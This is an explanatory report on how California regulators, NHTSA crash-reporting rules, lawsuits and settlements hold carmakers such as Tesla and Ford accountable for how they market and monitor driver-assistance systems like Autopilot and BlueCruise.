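A federal appeals court has made it harder for buyers who feel misled to make companies pay for overstatement. Tesla's website said that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A trial judge let thousands of California buyers sue over this as a group, but the appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement. According to Claims Journal, the court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. But few buyers will hire a lawyer on their own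 to recover the price of an option.

### California and the name Autopilot

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, first accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022. It objected to the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

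Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars need supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). That fairly describes the owner's manual, but a buyer sees the system's name first and may never open the manual.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the findings on 16 December but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name Autopilot before the sales suspension took effect.

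On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada.

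Tesla may have profited from obeying the ruling. It dropped Autopilot when it moved to $99 subscriptions, and customers who want the car to steer may now have to subscribe. Electrek (2026) says the timing raised serious questions about Tesla's motives. Tesla could have wanted both to comply and to earn more from subscriptions.

Tesla is suing to overturn the ruling, which it says wrongly labels it a false advertiser. It filed the lawsuit four days before the California DMV cleared the company. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argues the department never proved that consumers were confused. The telephone survey on system names is some evidence of confusion, though mostly among people who had never driven a Level 2 car.

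The case shows that a regulator can force a carmaker to change a system's name. It was a weak deterrent, because Tesla used the disputed terms for years and then avoided suspension by dropping them. No one knows whether drivers understand the system better under its new name.

### A maker that knows less reports less

Makers can also choose not to learn, and American crash-reporting rules may give them a reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires them to report a crash in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user.

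The maker must report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), notice includes customer complaints and news stories, even if the maker has not verified them. But the order does not require the maker to equip its cars to report crashes automatically. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warns that a maker with good data links to its cars may report more crashes than one without them, simply because it hears about more.

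Suppose maker A's drivers have 100 reportable crashes and maker B's have 150 over the same distance. A's cars send back detailed data, so A learns of 95 crashes. B relies on complaints and news stories and learns of 60. B reports 37% fewer crashes than A, although its drivers had 50% more. Readers cannot correct for this using the public figures, which also leave out the miles driven. NHTSA says the reports are an early warning of defects, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

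Ford was slow to learn of two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. Ford already had programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB found that they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

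This does not show that Ford avoided the data to avoid reporting. It may have built the programmes for engineers who did not need crash alerts. More data can also help a maker by revealing faults early or showing in court what the driver did. The rule is documented to favour makers with less data, but no evidence shows that a maker has collected less for that reason.

The NTSB recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any maker technically able to monitor its cars to find and report crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged, saying that many of the suggested changes would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that a report takes two hours and that the average maker of Level 2 cars spends 172 hours a year on them. That is little work for a carmaker, but the estimate leaves out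 the cost of adding equipment to cars. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to seek changes.

A 2025 amendment has already narrowed the reporting rules. Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only condition it meets is that the car was towed away, as another statement by Consumer Reports explains. If the car at the roadworks follows an old lane marking into the cones, breaks its suspension and has to be towed, its maker doesn't have to report the crash as long as no airbag goes off and nobody is hurt. NHTSA's reason is that minor crashes seldom give it information it can act on, though drivers might still have learned something from reports of them.

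### What the public does not see

Makers may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of each crash report from the public: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. These would be the most useful parts for learning where a system fails. Few owners would search a federal database, but journalists, researchers and product testers do, and they could tell owners what they found.

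The makers withhold this information from the public but not from NHTSA, which sees the full reports. The agency says federal law forbids it to release confidential business information. Consumer Reports accepts that makers have a legitimate interest in keeping technical secrets from competitors, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) again questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

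Settlements keep other information out of court. In 2026, Tesla settled at least two lawsuits over fatal crashes. The first was over the death of Johna Story, 71, who was hit by a Tesla using Full Self-Driving in blinding sun glare in 2023 while she directed traffic around an earlier accident on an Arizona highway. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed.

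The second concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway at 70 mph. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. His family sued, saying he thought the car "would drive itself and he no longer needed to drive it", and blamed statements by Tesla and Musk. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, but Tesla settled confidentially in September.

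A trial would have examined what Mendoza Martinez believed about his car and where that belief came from, which researchers can almost never establish after a fatal crash. *Benavides* produced that kind of evidence because it reached a jury. Carscoops suggests that Tesla wanted to keep Musk's statements from similar scrutiny. The size of the *Benavides* verdict would be reason enough to settle, and families have their own reasons. Story's daughter was happy to put the case behind her, her lawyer said.

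Information about a crash can become public even when the case is settled. Story's death also led to a federal investigation, which has published findings about glare, and Bloomberg reconstructed the crash from public records.

### What ignorance can cost a maker

That investigation creates an incentive in the other direction. In 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect its cameras' very poor visibility until immediately before impact. Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older cars. The threat of a recall gives a maker a strong reason to fix the car but only a weak one to teach the driver, because NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles. However, the agency also uses crash reports to judge whether makers account for foreseeable misuse when designing their systems,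 so widespread misunderstanding among drivers could eventually count against a design.

Similarly, IIHS gives safety ratings for how well a car monitors its driver and issues reminders, both of which a carmaker can improve without explaining anything to customers.

Bad publicity can have a wider effect, because buyers may avoid a system they have seen in the news. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) reports that Ford defended its design and marketing choices as "thoughtful, deliberate" after the BlueCruise crashes. Ford later stressed that investigators had found no equipment failures and that alcohol had played a key part, according to ArcaMax. Both points are relevant to the crashes, but neither concerns whether owners understand what BlueCruise can do.

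Punitive damages are the largest of these costs on record, at $200 million in *Benavides*. However, courts may favor a maker merely because it issued warnings, as the Florida court partly did in *Tesla v. Banner*. In *Driving Uncertainty*, Falter discusses that case and *Ford v. Rushford*, a 2007 decision that a maker had no duty to add to the warnings in its manual for a user who had not read it. Under rulings like these, a maker can reduce its liability by printing more warnings, even if few customers will read them.
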